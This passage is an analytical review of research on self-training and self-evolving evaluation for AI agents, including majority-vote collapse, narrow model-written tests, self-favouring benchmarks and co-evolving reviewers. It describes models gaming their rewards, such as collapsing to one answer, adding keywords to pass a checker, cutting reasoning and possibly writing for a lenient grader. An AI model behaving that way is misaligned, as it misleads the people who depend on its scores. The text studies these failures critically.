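With few problems to train on, the solver soon settles on an answer to each. Its rewards then stop varying, so further training has little effect on the weights. He et al. found that training on 512 problems changed the model's behaviour about twice as much as training on 32.

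The studies tested different remedies, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether collapse is avoidable. He et al. argue that collapse is inevitable when the reward comes from the model's current outputs. Shafayat et al. avoided that condition by recording the original model's majority answers once and using them as a fixed key. A solver that answers 1 to everything then earns a reward only where the key is 1. However, the key can't improve with the solver, and any errors in it are permanent.

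A small number of true answers can also show when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on their other tests peaked at nearly the same step. The true answers are the external anchor, meaning evidence that no agent in the loop can write, see or select, as long as the solver never trains on them.

The agreement score is a poor substitute for that check because it can be high whether accuracy holds up or collapses. In the DAPO run, agreement jumped when accuracy collapsed, and the model's outputs moved sharply away from the original model's. On the easiest third of the problems, agreement also rose quickly and settled at about 0.9, but accuracy held up. The size of the change in the model's outputs distinguished these two cases better, though it doesn't directly measure correctness.

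He and colleagues used the timing of the collapse to measure the model. Their Model Collapse Step is the step at which the rewards match those from true answers less than 1% of the time. With settings chosen to hasten failure, seven models took between 14 and 195 steps to reach it. The models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. Calculating the Model Collapse Step as defined requires true answers, although the researchers present it as a test that needs none.

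### Why training can work when the agreed answer is wrong

Correct majority answers help, but some gains seem possible without them. He et al. trained their model on 32 problems where its majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, its majority answer was correct on none of them, yet its scores on two outside maths tests had improved. Gains on outside tests therefore don't show that the majority answers were correct.

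*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. Each training step combines changes from many questions, and each question accounts for less than 1% of the resulting change in its own answers. If the wrong majority answers have nothing in common, the changes from them point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out. Changes from right answers reinforce one another because those answers depend on shared skills.

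Wilson and colleagues compared the overall direction of training under majority-vote rewards with the direction under rewards based on true answers. For five models at the start of training, the two directions were the same within measurement error. They then corrupted about 20% of the true rewards. Random corruption left the direction unchanged, but corrupting the same share by a rule based on response length reduced the match with the true direction to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Corrupting about 31% of the rewards by that rule turned training slightly against the true direction.

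This helps explain how agreement training can begin well and end badly. Varied mistakes do little harm at first, but giving every question the same answer is an error they all share. A self-play generator could create shared errors much sooner by producing many tasks with the same fault. This last point is an inference, because Wilson and colleagues used fixed problems.

Wilson and colleagues' results also don't show that majority votes can replace true answers for a whole run. They trained one model and report results up to step 20. By then, its majority answers on a 500-problem maths test were right 77.2% of the time, up from 74.7%, while training on true answers raised the figure to 84.5%. Twenty steps is more training than it sounds, because each step used 256 problems, for a total of 5,120. Shafayat and colleagues' solver had seen 6,400 to 9,600 problems at its peak. But the runs stopped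 before the point where other studies saw a collapse, and Wilson and colleagues report that the randomness of the model's outputs rose sharply after step 15.

They also found a drawback to fixed keys. Majority answers from the original model were nearly as accurate as those from the current one, but training on them moved the solver much less in the direction that training on true answers would have. Shafayat and colleagues got similar accuracy from fixed and changing keys, so the size of this drawback may depend on the model or the length of training.

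### Other models and other kinds of answer

Much of the favourable evidence comes from Qwen models and mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) tested majority-vote rewards on Qwen and Llama models in several subjects. Only the Qwen models with extra mathematical training improved. A general Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved temporarily on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as it moved towards a single output.

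Agreement training improved a 3-billion-parameter Llama model when Rahman and colleagues had first trained it on worked solutions that showed the reasoning, and the improvement was larger when they had also trained it on a large amount of mathematical text. Training it first on final solutions without the reasoning didn't help. This supports He and colleagues' view that the outcome depends heavily on what the model can do before agreement training.

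A stricter kind of agreement may also help. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses votes on both the original question and a rephrased version. When three Qwen models were trained on maths problems, the accuracy of ordinary majority votes fell sharply, while accuracy under the new method stayed stable. Rephrasing can expose answers that depend on a question's wording, but not a solver that answers 1 to everything, because its answer is the same for every phrasing.

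Agreement is harder to define when the answer is a program. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that two correct programs can look completely different. It tests four rewards for the model's confidence in its own output, which don't require comparing answers. The best reached 16.6% on a programming benchmark after 30 steps, but all four later levelled off or got worse. The models had become more confident by leaving out most of their reasoning, and by step 100 their responses had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, to roughly 1,000 or fewer.

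Pu and colleagues avoided the comparison problem by asking solvers to predict outputs, which software can compare exactly. For a solver that writes code, the closest equivalent is to run several programs on the same inputs and compare what they do. The result depends on which inputs the loop tries, since two programs can agree on every test and still differ on an untested input.

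## What tests written by one model leave out

Validity gates also miss untested inputs, because they can reject a faulty test but can't add one that the generator never wrote. Optimising against a suite of valid, correctly marked tests can therefore still give misleading results if the suite covers too little of the target work.

### A gain on the suite, a loss in real use

Suppose a bug-fixing agent repairs 70% of real bugs, but its tests cover only the 60% of bugs that involve a single file. A new instruction tells the agent to edit only the file where the fault appears.

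| Real bugs | Share of all bugs | Repaired before | Repaired after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single file, covered by the suite | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Several files, not covered | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| All | 100% | 70% | 68% |

The agent's score on the suite rises by 10 points, so the loop keeps the instruction, even though the agent is now 2 points worse at its job.

If the suite covers a share c of real cases and the agent gains g points on them, a fall of g × c/(1 − c) points on the other cases cancels the gain. Here the suite covers 60% of cases and the agent gained 10 points on them, so a 15-point fall would cancel the gain. The agent lost 20 points on the other cases, so its overall performance fell. With 90% coverage, only a 90-point fall would cancel the same gain.

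Narrow tests count as eval collapse when the loop has made them narrow. If the suite had originally covered 90% of real bugs, including three quarters of those involving several files, the same instruction would have left its score at 70%, and the loop would have had no reason to keep it. Once coverage has fallen to 60%, the instruction looks like a clear improvement.

An agent can improve on the cases its tests cover without getting worse on the others. Wei and colleagues' self-play system trained on bugs that a model had inserted and still improved on human-written benchmarks.

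### Why a generator leaves cases out

A language model writes tests by sampling, so it mostly produces outputs to which it assigns high probability. If 2% of real bugs involve time zones, a random sample of 40 real bugs has a 55% chance of including one. But if the generator writes a time-zone bug only once in a thousand attempts, a set of 40 generated bugs has a 4% chance of including one.

Tests written by one model can resemble one another even when the prompt asks for variety. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for translation tests, using a prompt that asked for varied topics, lengths and styles. In Bemba and Aymara, for which the models have little training data, each model's texts resembled its own texts on other topics more than the other models' texts. All three models used a narrower range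 of words than human writers.

A generator related to the solver can share its gaps in knowledge as well as its mistakes. If neither has learned that countries sometimes change their time zones, the solver's code won't handle the change and the generator's tests won't check for it.

Xu and colleagues found a related effect. A model that had to write a reference translation along with each text produced texts that it could translate better. Gemini's translations from Bemba improved from 8.49 to 2.73 on an error scale where lower is better, while GPT-4.1's and Claude's improved by less than a point. Test generators often write the question and the answer together, so they may also favour questions they can already answer.

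### How much models favour themselves

If a model writes tests that suit its own strengths, it should do better on them than on tests written by humans. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this for seven models in *Silencer*. They divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models, then compared this ratio on the model's own benchmark and on a human-written one. On average, the ratio was 0.103 higher on the model's own maths benchmark and 0.058 higher on its language-understanding benchmark. If the reference models average 60%, those differences equal about 6 and 3.5 percentage points.

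Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of that advantage in maths and 80% in language understanding to wrong answer keys that repeated the model's own mistakes. They attribute only 18% and 11% to the choice of questions, which was worth about 1.5 points in maths and half a point in language understanding, on the same assumption about the reference models. The rest came from writing style. These estimates rely on OpenAI's o3-mini in place of human markers.

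Xu and colleagues used each test to rank the three models' translations from first to third, then compared each model's average rank on its own tests with its average rank on the other models' tests. The table shows how many places each model gained on its own tests, averaged over four languages with little training data.

| The model's role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
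| Wrote the texts, with separate software scoring the translations | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Wrote the texts and judged the translations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

When a model both wrote and judged the tests, it ranked itself first in all three cases. The effect nearly disappeared when the texts were in English. Choosing the 50 most varied texts out of 200 also reduced the advantage a model got from writing them, though Gemini and GPT-4.1 kept most of it.

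Most agent-written software tests use English and popular programming languages, so the small English effect is probably the better guide to them. Results for an obscure library or an in-house language might be closer to those for Bemba, but neither study tested that.

Neither study directly measures which topics the tests cover. If every model leaves the same topic out of its tests, none gains an advantage and the measured bias is zero. An optimisation loop compares successive versions of one agent, and tests that suit their model family may help them all equally. A large self-bias could then leave the ranking of versions unchanged, while a shared omission could reverse it.

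### Self-play and the bugs that people write

Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, looked for this kind of drift in a self-play loop. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, learned both to plant bugs in correct Python functions and to repair them. A planted bug was valid if the program ran and failed at least one existing test, and the model earned the full reward for planting it if between a quarter and three quarters of the repair attempts succeeded. Neither rule favours bugs that a programmer would plausibly write.

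The test of repairs used 127 programming tasks that the Qwen model hadn't trained on, each with four faulty programs. People made two of these by planting bugs in a correct solution or editing a wrong solution by GPT-5-mini. The other two were failed solutions by the Qwen model itself and by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

Training appeared to work inside the loop, where the generator's bugs became harder for a fixed solver and the solver became better at repairing bugs from a fixed generator. But on the outside tasks, the repair rate rose early in training and then fell, most sharply for the two kinds of bug that people had worked on.

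The remedy, anchoring, uses 900 reference bugs taken from the training tasks and drawn from the same four sources. Some of these bugs replace generated ones in the solver's training. The generator also earns a bonus when its edits resemble reference edits more closely than its recent edits did on average. The table gives the percentage of bugs repaired.

| Training | Planted by people | Model errors edited by people | Qwen errors | gpt-oss errors |
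|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Plain self-play | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 |
| Anchored, all four sources | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| Anchored, human bugs only | 67.5 | 37.8 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In these results, plain self-play still beats the untrained model on human bugs, so the decline is from an earlier peak. The researchers may have avoided the worst of the decline because they used 81 separate tasks with the same kinds of bug to choose which version of each model to report. A closed loop has no such tasks, so it can't select versions this way.

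Anchoring kept performance steadier during training but had little effect on the final human-bug scores. It gained 1.3 points over plain self-play, which is fewer than two bugs out of 127 and could easily be chance. Using only human references gained 3.8 points, or about five bugs, but lowered the score on gpt-oss errors. Scores improved most clearly on models' errors, and only when the reference set included them, so anchoring seems to help most with whatever the references contain. Some of that improvement may come from familiarity, since the reference and test bugs came from the same sources. On DebugBench, a separate collection of bugs, the untrained model repaired 55.0%, plain self-play 58.7% and anchored self-play 60.3%.

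Choi and colleagues don't fully explain two other results. Plain self-play repaired 31.7% of human bugs when the two roles shared weights and 28.5% when they had separate weights. Separate weights evidently didn't help, but both figures are about half the 63.7% in the main results. This would be a severe decline if the lower figures came from late in training.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek model, where plain self-play lowered the human-bug score from 51.6% to 50.8%, a difference of one bug. Across the three kinds of training and four kinds of bug, ten of the twelve changes from the untrained model match those for Qwen to a tenth of a point. Independent training runs would almost never match that closely, so the table may contain an error, and the replication deserves little weight until someone checks the table.

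### Epiplexity, a measure of what is left to learn

Anchoring needs a supply of real examples. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that self-play keeps working only if each round contains more structure that the solver can learn. They estimate that structure with epiplexity, a recent measure that needs only the generated tasks.

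A set of tasks and solutions can be described in two parts, the first setting out the patterns they follow and the second spelling out everything those patterns fail to predict. Epiplexity is the length of the first part in the description with the shortest total length, among those that a model of limited size and computing time could use. Copies of one easy exercise have low epiplexity because there is little to describe, and so do random answer keys, because they follow no pattern. Epiplexity is high when the tasks share complex patterns that the model can learn.

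To estimate it, the researchers train a model on the tasks and record how poorly it predicts each piece of text before learning from it. They then measure the same thing after training and add up the improvement:

Σ [log 1/P<sub>before</sub>(z) − log 1/P<sub>after</sub>(z)]

Here P is the probability the model assigns to each piece of text z. If a set of tasks takes 900 bits to predict at first and 300 after training, its epiplexity is about 600 bits. A set of near-copies of old tasks might go from 320 to 300, for an epiplexity of 20. To limit how much memorising adds to the score, the researchers measure at the point in training that best balances the length of the patterns against the accuracy of predictions on text held back from training.

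Liu and colleagues applied this to coding self-play modelled on *Absolute Zero*. Epiplexity swung sharply from round to round instead of rising, while the solver got worse and the variety of the generator's problems collapsed. Tasks that involved writing a program from examples contained much more learnable structure than tasks that involved predicting a program's output or input, so if the generator drifted away from the first type, the solver would have much less to learn.

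Rewards can rise while this happens. A solver passes more tasks when they repeat patterns it already knows, and a generator can keep familiar patterns difficult by adding clutter, as the Lean generator did. To support this point, Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies of solvers that exploited their scorers or relied on memorised knowledge. They do not use rewards from their own runs, which they describe as small-scale.

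Epiplexity could show when a generator is running out of new material, but it can't measure coverage of the target work. A rich and varied set of date bugs could have high epiplexity while covering no other kind of bug. Liu and colleagues say that epiplexity can't replace accuracy on real tasks and that few researchers have yet validated it.

### Models that review their own code

A model might be able to find the gaps in its own work if asked in a separate step. *Broken by Default* (2026) describes an experiment with 89 model-written programs that a theorem prover had shown to be insecure. When each model reviewed its own programs for security, the models recognised 70 of the 89 (78.7%) as vulnerable, though they hadn't avoided the flaws while writing.

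*Articulate but Wrong* (2026) found a lower average detection rate and large differences between models. Models updated old Python code to the current version of the language and then checked whether it still behaved the same way. They caught about 68% of the changes in behaviour. One model missed every change it had made, while the model that made the most caught all of its own. Several models correctly explained that division works differently in the two versions and then declared the behaviour unchanged. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), self-review also had opposite outcomes for Claude and Codex, which suggests that they do different amounts of checking before submitting a first draft.

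These results transfer only partly to test-writing. A test writer has to think of the case without seeing the faulty line that a reviewer sees, so the share of missing tests that a model could name is probably lower than 68% or 79%. The security result suggests that separately asking a model to list untested cases could recover some of them. This is likely to work worst where it is most needed, on cases the model itself gets wrong. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites research in which models' preference for their own output was mostly justified, because better writers are also better judges, but did harm on the items they themselves got wrong.

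### Whether more generators help

Using several models to write the tests reduces favouritism. When Yuan and colleagues combined benchmarks from three models, the average self-bias was 0.031, and with seven it was 0.008. Much of that drop is dilution, since each model's own questions fall from a third of the set to a seventh, which alone would lower the bias to about 0.013. The combined benchmark's correlation with a human-written one also rose, from 0.909 to 0.937. However, that correlation was measured across models that differ widely in ability, which are easier to rank than two neighbouring versions of one agent.

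When generators work together, adding more of them may add little variety. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss and write research proposals, and estimated the effective number of distinct ideas. This number fell from 1.03 per agent in groups of three to 0.47 in groups of seven, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. They attribute this more to the way the agents interact than to the models themselves.

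Research proposals are very different from tests, and a set of proposals can vary in meaning without covering any particular list of cases. The effect of discussion is the finding most likely to apply to tests as well. A developer with several generators could have each one write tests without seeing the others' work, then combine the tests.

Models from different developers notice different things. *LLM Code Reviews*, a self-published comparison, found that no single model identified more than about 64% of the confirmed defects in a set of code. But a defect that every reviewer missed would probably not be on the confirmed list, so the comparison can't show how many defects they all miss.

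Tests written by models from different developers may leave out the same things, because developers train their models on much of the same public text and code. Results from Choi and colleagues weakly suggest this. On the same tasks, the untrained Qwen model repaired 7.1% of its own errors and 7.0% of those made by gpt-oss, a model from another developer. If Qwen's blind spots were unique to Qwen, it should have repaired a larger share of gpt-oss's errors than of its own, although gpt-oss's errors may be harder to repair for other reasons.

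The value of adding another test generator depends on how much its omissions overlap with those of the existing ones. Suppose two generators each leave out 30% of the important cases. If their omissions are independent, together they miss only 9%. But if training data common to all models causes every generator to leave out the same 20%, at least 20% will be missed however many generators the developer adds. The developer can't tell from the tests alone which situation applies, but could estimate the share of cases that every generator misses by taking 50 recent bug reports from users and counting those that match no test. Ten unmatched reports would put that share at about 20%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

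## Whether evaluators that improve with the agents avoid collapse

A developer who finds that a test suite misses a fifth of real cases will want to add the missing cases, which means changing the tests while the agent is still improving. Several research groups see changing the tests as the solution to collapse, though so far it has mostly looked like the cause. They argue that a fixed test limits how far an agent can improve, so the tests should improve too.

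### The case against fixed tests

Iacob and colleagues make this argument most fully. Their own search had stalled once a fixed evaluation could no longer distinguish between the candidates. Writing a harder benchmark helps only briefly, because new ones now saturate within months.

Whoever writes a fixed test also decides in advance what counts as better. Iacob and colleagues point to two recent coding benchmarks on which different companies' models came out ahead. GPT-5.5 did better on DeepSWE, which uses tasks that models can't have memorised, while Claude did better on FrontierCode, which tests whether a project could merge the code.

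The argument is stronger still when the scorer is a model, because an agent can learn to get high scores from a judge that never changes. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) includes a run in which the same unchanged AI reviewer scored an AI writer's papers throughout. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers used to compare writers, although half of the human-written papers in the same data were accepted and half rejected. Its decisions no longer distinguished better writers from worse ones.

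*Digital Red Queen* (2026) offers some evidence that optimising against a changing target can work. Language models wrote small programs that compete in a game for control of a virtual computer. Programs that evolved against a growing set of opponents became better at beating human-written programs they had not faced before, though they also became less diverse. The rules for deciding the winner stayed fixed throughout.

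Iacob and colleagues accept that "improvement" stops meaning anything if the target can change without constraint. They therefore ask how to change an evaluator without losing track of what it should measure.

### How good agent-written evaluations are at the start

Agents often write poor evaluators, so one that improves may still start from a low level. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) built AgentEvalBench to measure how well models write evaluations. The benchmark has 20 agents for jobs such as trip planning and processing medical documents, each with five test scenarios. A model writes two evaluations for each agent, one from a general request and one from a specific request, such as checking whether the agent extracts medical terms correctly. An evaluation succeeds if it runs on the first attempt and gives meaningful results.

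| How the model wrote the evaluation | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| From one prompt, without tools | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| As a coding agent that saw the source code | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| As a coding agent that also saw recorded runs | 17.5% | 35.0% |
| The same, but planning first | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| EvalAgent | 62.5% | 65.0% |

EvalAgent, the researchers' system, adds written guidance, reusable code and up-to-date software documentation to the method above it. With Sonnet, it leads the agent that saw only source code by just two evaluations out of 40, but that agent's figure is inflated because some of its evaluations ran on stand-in data instead of real behaviour.

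Some of the failed evaluations gave every metric a score of zero. Others used the agent's own answers as the answer key, so any agent would have received the same score. Tests like these cannot distinguish better agents from worse ones, even before optimisation begins.

With Sonnet, nine of EvalAgent's 14 failures came from one software setting, and Zhou and colleagues estimate that fixing it would raise the success rate to 87.5%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

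An evaluation can run without errors and still score outputs wrongly. Depending on the method, 35% to 75% of the evaluations written without EvalAgent counted keywords, compared with 20% of EvalAgent's. One of them scored travel plans by searching for 30 action verbs, so a remark that a museum was closed scored as well as a detailed plan for visiting it. An agent optimised against that evaluation could raise its score by adding those verbs.

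Zhang and colleagues measured how closely the verdicts of agent-written checkers agree with official verdicts that had passed a separate set of quality checks. Their system, Veritas, gives a coding agent a list of the evidence its checker will receive, a searchable library of rules for fields such as finance and law, and nine short principles for writing checkers. The agent writes each checker without seeing a correct solution or any attempt at the task. The table uses the same agreement scale as before, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

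| Benchmark | Best of seven ordinary harnesses | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 0.47 | 0.55 |

If half the attempts deserve to pass and the checker passes half, an agreement of 0.72 means 14% of verdicts are wrong, and 0.47 means about 27% are. The researchers added the last two benchmarks after they finished designing Veritas, so the lower figures on those two are the better guide to new kinds of task.

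When the harnesses did deliver a checker, most of its errors were rejections of correct work. In a loop, these do less harm than wrong acceptances, because they lose good changes but don't let in bad ones. But most of the attempts in this study were artificial, such as a correct solution with one line removed, and none came from an agent that had optimised against the checker. Once an agent does that, even a low rate of wrong acceptances matters. If a checker wrongly accepts 2% of bad changes and a loop tries 100 independent bad changes, there is an 87% chance that it accepts at least one.

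### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluators

The Red Queen Gödel Machine searches over complete workspaces. Each workspace is a set of code files that contains an agent for the task, an evaluator, and a third agent, the meta-agent, that edits the code. When the task is writing papers, the search works as follows:

1. It starts from one workspace, in which the writer and the reviewer are single model calls with short instructions. The system makes a frozen copy of this reviewer the official one.
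2. To create a new workspace, the system picks a promising existing one and its meta-agent edits the code, which can include the meta-agent's own. The choice depends on how well a workspace's descendants have done, because some edits pay off only later.
3. To test a writer, the system has the official reviewer judge its papers. To test a reviewer, it compares the reviewer's verdicts with human decisions on human-written papers.
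4. At a checkpoint, the system compares the official reviewer with the other reviewers that the search has produced, using those human decisions. The best one becomes the official reviewer, and the current one wins ties.
5. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that the old reviewer gave. Writers have to earn new scores, while results based on human decisions remain.

The period between replacements is called an epoch. The official reviewer can't change within an epoch, so the scores in it are comparable. Checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on, so later reviewers stay in place longer and the amount of repeated testing is limited. The researchers found that they had to delete the old scores, because when they kept them, a new reviewer barely changed the ranking of the workspaces.

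The comparison at a checkpoint uses a cautious estimate of each reviewer's accuracy. If a reviewer has been right S times and wrong F times, a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution describes how accurate it might plausibly be, and its score is the 5th percentile of that distribution. A reviewer that is right on 40 papers out of 50 scores 0.69, higher than the 0.61 for one that is right on 5 out of 5, because there is more evidence of its accuracy.

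For mathematical proofs, the anchor in this design is a set of human grades. For code, it is a set of accept-or-reject labels from human code reviews or, on DeepSWE, patches known to pass or fail the benchmark's tests. The basic comparison doesn't use the writer's own papers, so a reviewer can't get promoted by grading them leniently. SEAL used outside evidence to judge each new agent, whereas this system uses it to judge the reviewers.

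An optional extra rule targets reviewers that are too kind to AI-written text. At each replacement, the system collects the AI-written papers that the outgoing reviewer had accepted. The score for later reviewers becomes

p<sub>+</sub>/2 + p<sub>−</sub>/4 + r/4

Here p<sub>+</sub> is the share of accepted human papers that the reviewer also accepts, p<sub>−</sub> is the share of rejected human papers that it also rejects, and r is the share of the collected AI papers that it rejects. A reviewer that accepts everything or rejects everything scores ½, so neither shortcut helps. But the rule treats every collected AI paper as deserving rejection, so if some were good, it rewards reviewers for wrongly rejecting them.

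Iacob and colleagues prove that, if the system measures accuracy on the anchor exactly, every evaluator replacement based on the anchor alone raises that accuracy. Under those conditions, evaluators can't get steadily worse at judging the anchor's examples. The proof doesn't cover how well they judge the agents' outputs, which may look quite different from those examples.

### Coding gains and a run of lenient reviewers

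Coding provides the best outside evidence, because the benchmark's own tests check the final agents on tasks that the search never used. On 28 such tasks from DeepSWE, at the model's lowest effort setting, the Red Queen coder passed 23 (82.1%) and the coder from a similar search with a fixed evaluator passed 21 (75.0%). The difference was again two tasks at medium effort and one at high effort. On 166 tasks from Polyglot, another coding benchmark, the Red Queen coder passed 71.7% and the fixed-evaluator coder 69.9%, a difference of three tasks.

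All these differences favour the Red Queen system, but each is small enough to be due to chance, and each comparison used only one search per method. On DeepSWE, the Red Queen search also used more tokens before it found its best coder (587 million compared with 429 million).

It isn't clear that the changing reviewer caused the gain. Iacob and colleagues compared the reviewers' verdicts during the DeepSWE search with the test results for the same patches. Every reviewer before the last accepted at least 80% of the patches that failed the tests, so they gave the search almost no information. The last reviewer accepted only 21% of the failing patches, but it also accepted only 35% of those that passed. The search had produced the winning coder before that reviewer took over.

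The co-evolution may also have helped because work on the reviewer could have improved the coder directly. Of the accepted edits that changed code, 83% affected both roles or code that they shared.

The reviewers' scores on the anchor had risen from 0.03 to 0.22 by the time the winning coder appeared, but their verdicts were still nearly useless. Part of the rise came from the cautious estimate, which increases as evidence accumulates even if accuracy stays the same. The first replacement, for example, had the same basic design as the reviewer it replaced. An anchored evaluator can therefore be promoted several times before its verdicts are useful.

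### Better graders, but uncertain proofs

The University of Cambridge article quotes an earlier version of the paper as reporting that co-evolved graders were 9% more accurate against ground truth. The current version omits that figure and reports that the best co-evolved grader agreed with human grades more often than the alternatives did, and that finding it cost a third as much as the search with a fixed evaluator. Human grades on held-out proofs are evidence from outside the system, so the claim about agreement is among the better-supported ones.

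How much the replacements contributed is less certain. In a separate experiment with a different model, the researchers tested four graders on the same 548 human-graded proofs. The full system's grader matched the human grade exactly 67.3% of the time. Graders from two searches that never replaced the official evaluator did so 56.0% and 65.7% of the time. Those two differ by 9.7 percentage points, while the full system's grader leads the better one by 1.6.

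Three AI graders, and no humans, marked each prover's attempts at 20 Olympiad problems. One of the graders had evolved alongside the Red Queen prover. The table gives the number of proofs that received full marks.

| Prover | Published grader | Grader from the fixed-evaluator search | Grader from the Red Queen search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built system | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Fixed-evaluator search | 9 | 9 | 9 |
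| Best Red Queen prover | 8 | 9 | 12 |

The graders count the same number of complete proofs from the first two provers, but the grader that evolved with the Red Queen prover counts more from that prover than the others do. That grader also raises the Red Queen prover's average mark. With all three graders, the Red Queen prover averaged 4.33 out of 7 and the hand-built system 4.07. Without that grader, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08.

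The generous grader's scores may be correct, since it was also the most accurate on human-graded proofs. But the prover may have learned to write proofs that this grader scores too highly. The difference in scores amounts to three or four proofs, which a human expert could mark.

### Papers that only AI reviewers have judged

AI reviewers accepted the co-evolved writers' papers 1.78 to 1.86 times as often as the baseline writer's. The table shows the four reviewers' acceptance rates and their results on 100 held-out human papers, half of which human reviewers had accepted.

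| Reviewer | Accuracy on human papers | Accepts human papers | Accepts baseline writer | Accepts Red Queen writer at similar cost | Accepts best Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published prompt (Sakana) | 63% | 13% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Published agent (DGM-H) | 73% | 25% | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| From the fixed-evaluator search | 88% | 45% | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| From the Red Queen search | 80% | 32% | 10% | 29% | 31% |
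| Average | | | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

The reported ratios are arithmetically correct, since 38.8 is 1.78 times 21.8 and 40.5 is 1.86 times 21.8. One panel member came from the same search as the writers, but excluding it lowers the ratios only to 1.64 and 1.70. With the panel's most accurate member, the ratios were smaller, at 1.27 and 1.34. The Red Queen writers still did better with every reviewer, so they hadn't merely learned to satisfy one of them.

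But no human read the papers. Each writer worked from the title and abstract of an existing paper, and the described set-up doesn't include running experiments. A high acceptance rate therefore shows that the text convinced AI reviewers, which may have little to do with whether the research is sound.

The third headline figure, that a baseline reviewer accepted AI-written papers at up to 1.91 times the rate for human-written ones, comes from the same table. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted 86% of the best Red Queen writer's papers and 45% of the human ones. Iacob and colleagues treat this as bias towards AI text, but the same 86% also counts towards the claim that the writer is good. It is evidence of quality only if the reviewer is right about those papers, and in that case the ratio doesn't show bias. Human verdicts on a sample of the papers would help show whether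 the reviewer is right.

The extra rule against lenient reviewers produced the last reviewer in the table, which accepts AI and human papers at similar rates, but that doesn't make it accurate on both. Its figures imply that it accepted 31 of the 50 human papers that human reviewers had accepted and one of the 50 they had rejected. If it judged AI papers equally well, nearly half of the best writer's papers would have to deserve acceptance. It is at least as likely that the reviewer still finds weak AI papers more convincing than weak human ones.

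### Harder tasks from recorded attempts

Another approach changes the tasks and leaves the agents unchanged. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes CUA-SEE, which tests agents that operate desktop software such as spreadsheets and email. CUA-SEE starts with 100 tasks from an existing benchmark, OSWorld, and rewrites each one over four rounds.

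In every round, several agents attempt the current tasks. The system sets aside attempts that failed because of a broken set-up and sorts the tasks by whether all, some or none of the agents could do them. An agent then proposes a harder version of each task, for example with more exact values, more steps or another software feature. The new version must keep the core of the original task, have a final state that software can check, and need no more than 85% of the 50 steps allowed.

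Another agent writes the checker as a series of small checks, about five per task. A separate agent, which can't see the checker, completes the task to show that it is possible. The checker has to accept that result and reject the untouched starting state. The two agents then look for mistakes in each other's work. These steps are more thorough than most validity gates in self-play.

People also judged 400 attempts by one agent, Kimi-K2.6, and agreed with the checkers 84% of the time. Agreement rose from 81% to 89% over the rounds, which suggests the checkers weren't getting worse. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two judges are more likely to agree by chance when most attempts fail.

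The tasks became harder and more varied. The number of distinct software operations they covered rose from 127 to 464, which addresses the problem of narrow tests. The table averages the five agents' results.

| Round | Average score, with partial credit after the start | Tasks fully completed | Gap between best and worst agent's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 77.6 | 77.6% | 21.0 points |
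| 1 | 60.6 | 35.8% | 8.8 points |
| 2 | 59.7 | 31.8% | 11.5 points |
| 3 | 54.0 | 23.0% | 7.3 points |
| 4 | 47.5 | 16.4% | 9.6 points |

Harder tasks did not separate these agents better. The gap between the best and worst agents was about 3.7 standard errors on the original tasks and at most 2.8 on the tasks from round 4, even after allowing for the lower noise of partial credit.

Wang and colleagues report that the tasks became more informative, but they measure this with 4p(1 − p), where p is the agents' average score on a task. Like the self-play rewards that peak at one half, this measure would be highest if all five agents earned half the credit on every task, even though such tasks couldn't rank the agents. The researchers acknowledge that it describes potential information rather than differences between agents. They also point out that agents with similar overall scores differ by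 20 to 37 points on particular applications.

Part of the narrowing may come from how the system chose its tasks. Three agents' attempts guided the rewriting, and their scores fell by 31 to 35 points. The scores of the two agents whose attempts were not used fell by 27 and 24 points. The guiding agents started with higher scores and so had more points to lose, but the new tasks may also have concentrated on their weaknesses.

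CUA-SEE could still be a good response to saturation. Agents still had room to improve their scores on the original benchmark, so it had lost little of its ability to distinguish between them. Harder tasks would probably help more on benchmarks where agents already score close to full marks.

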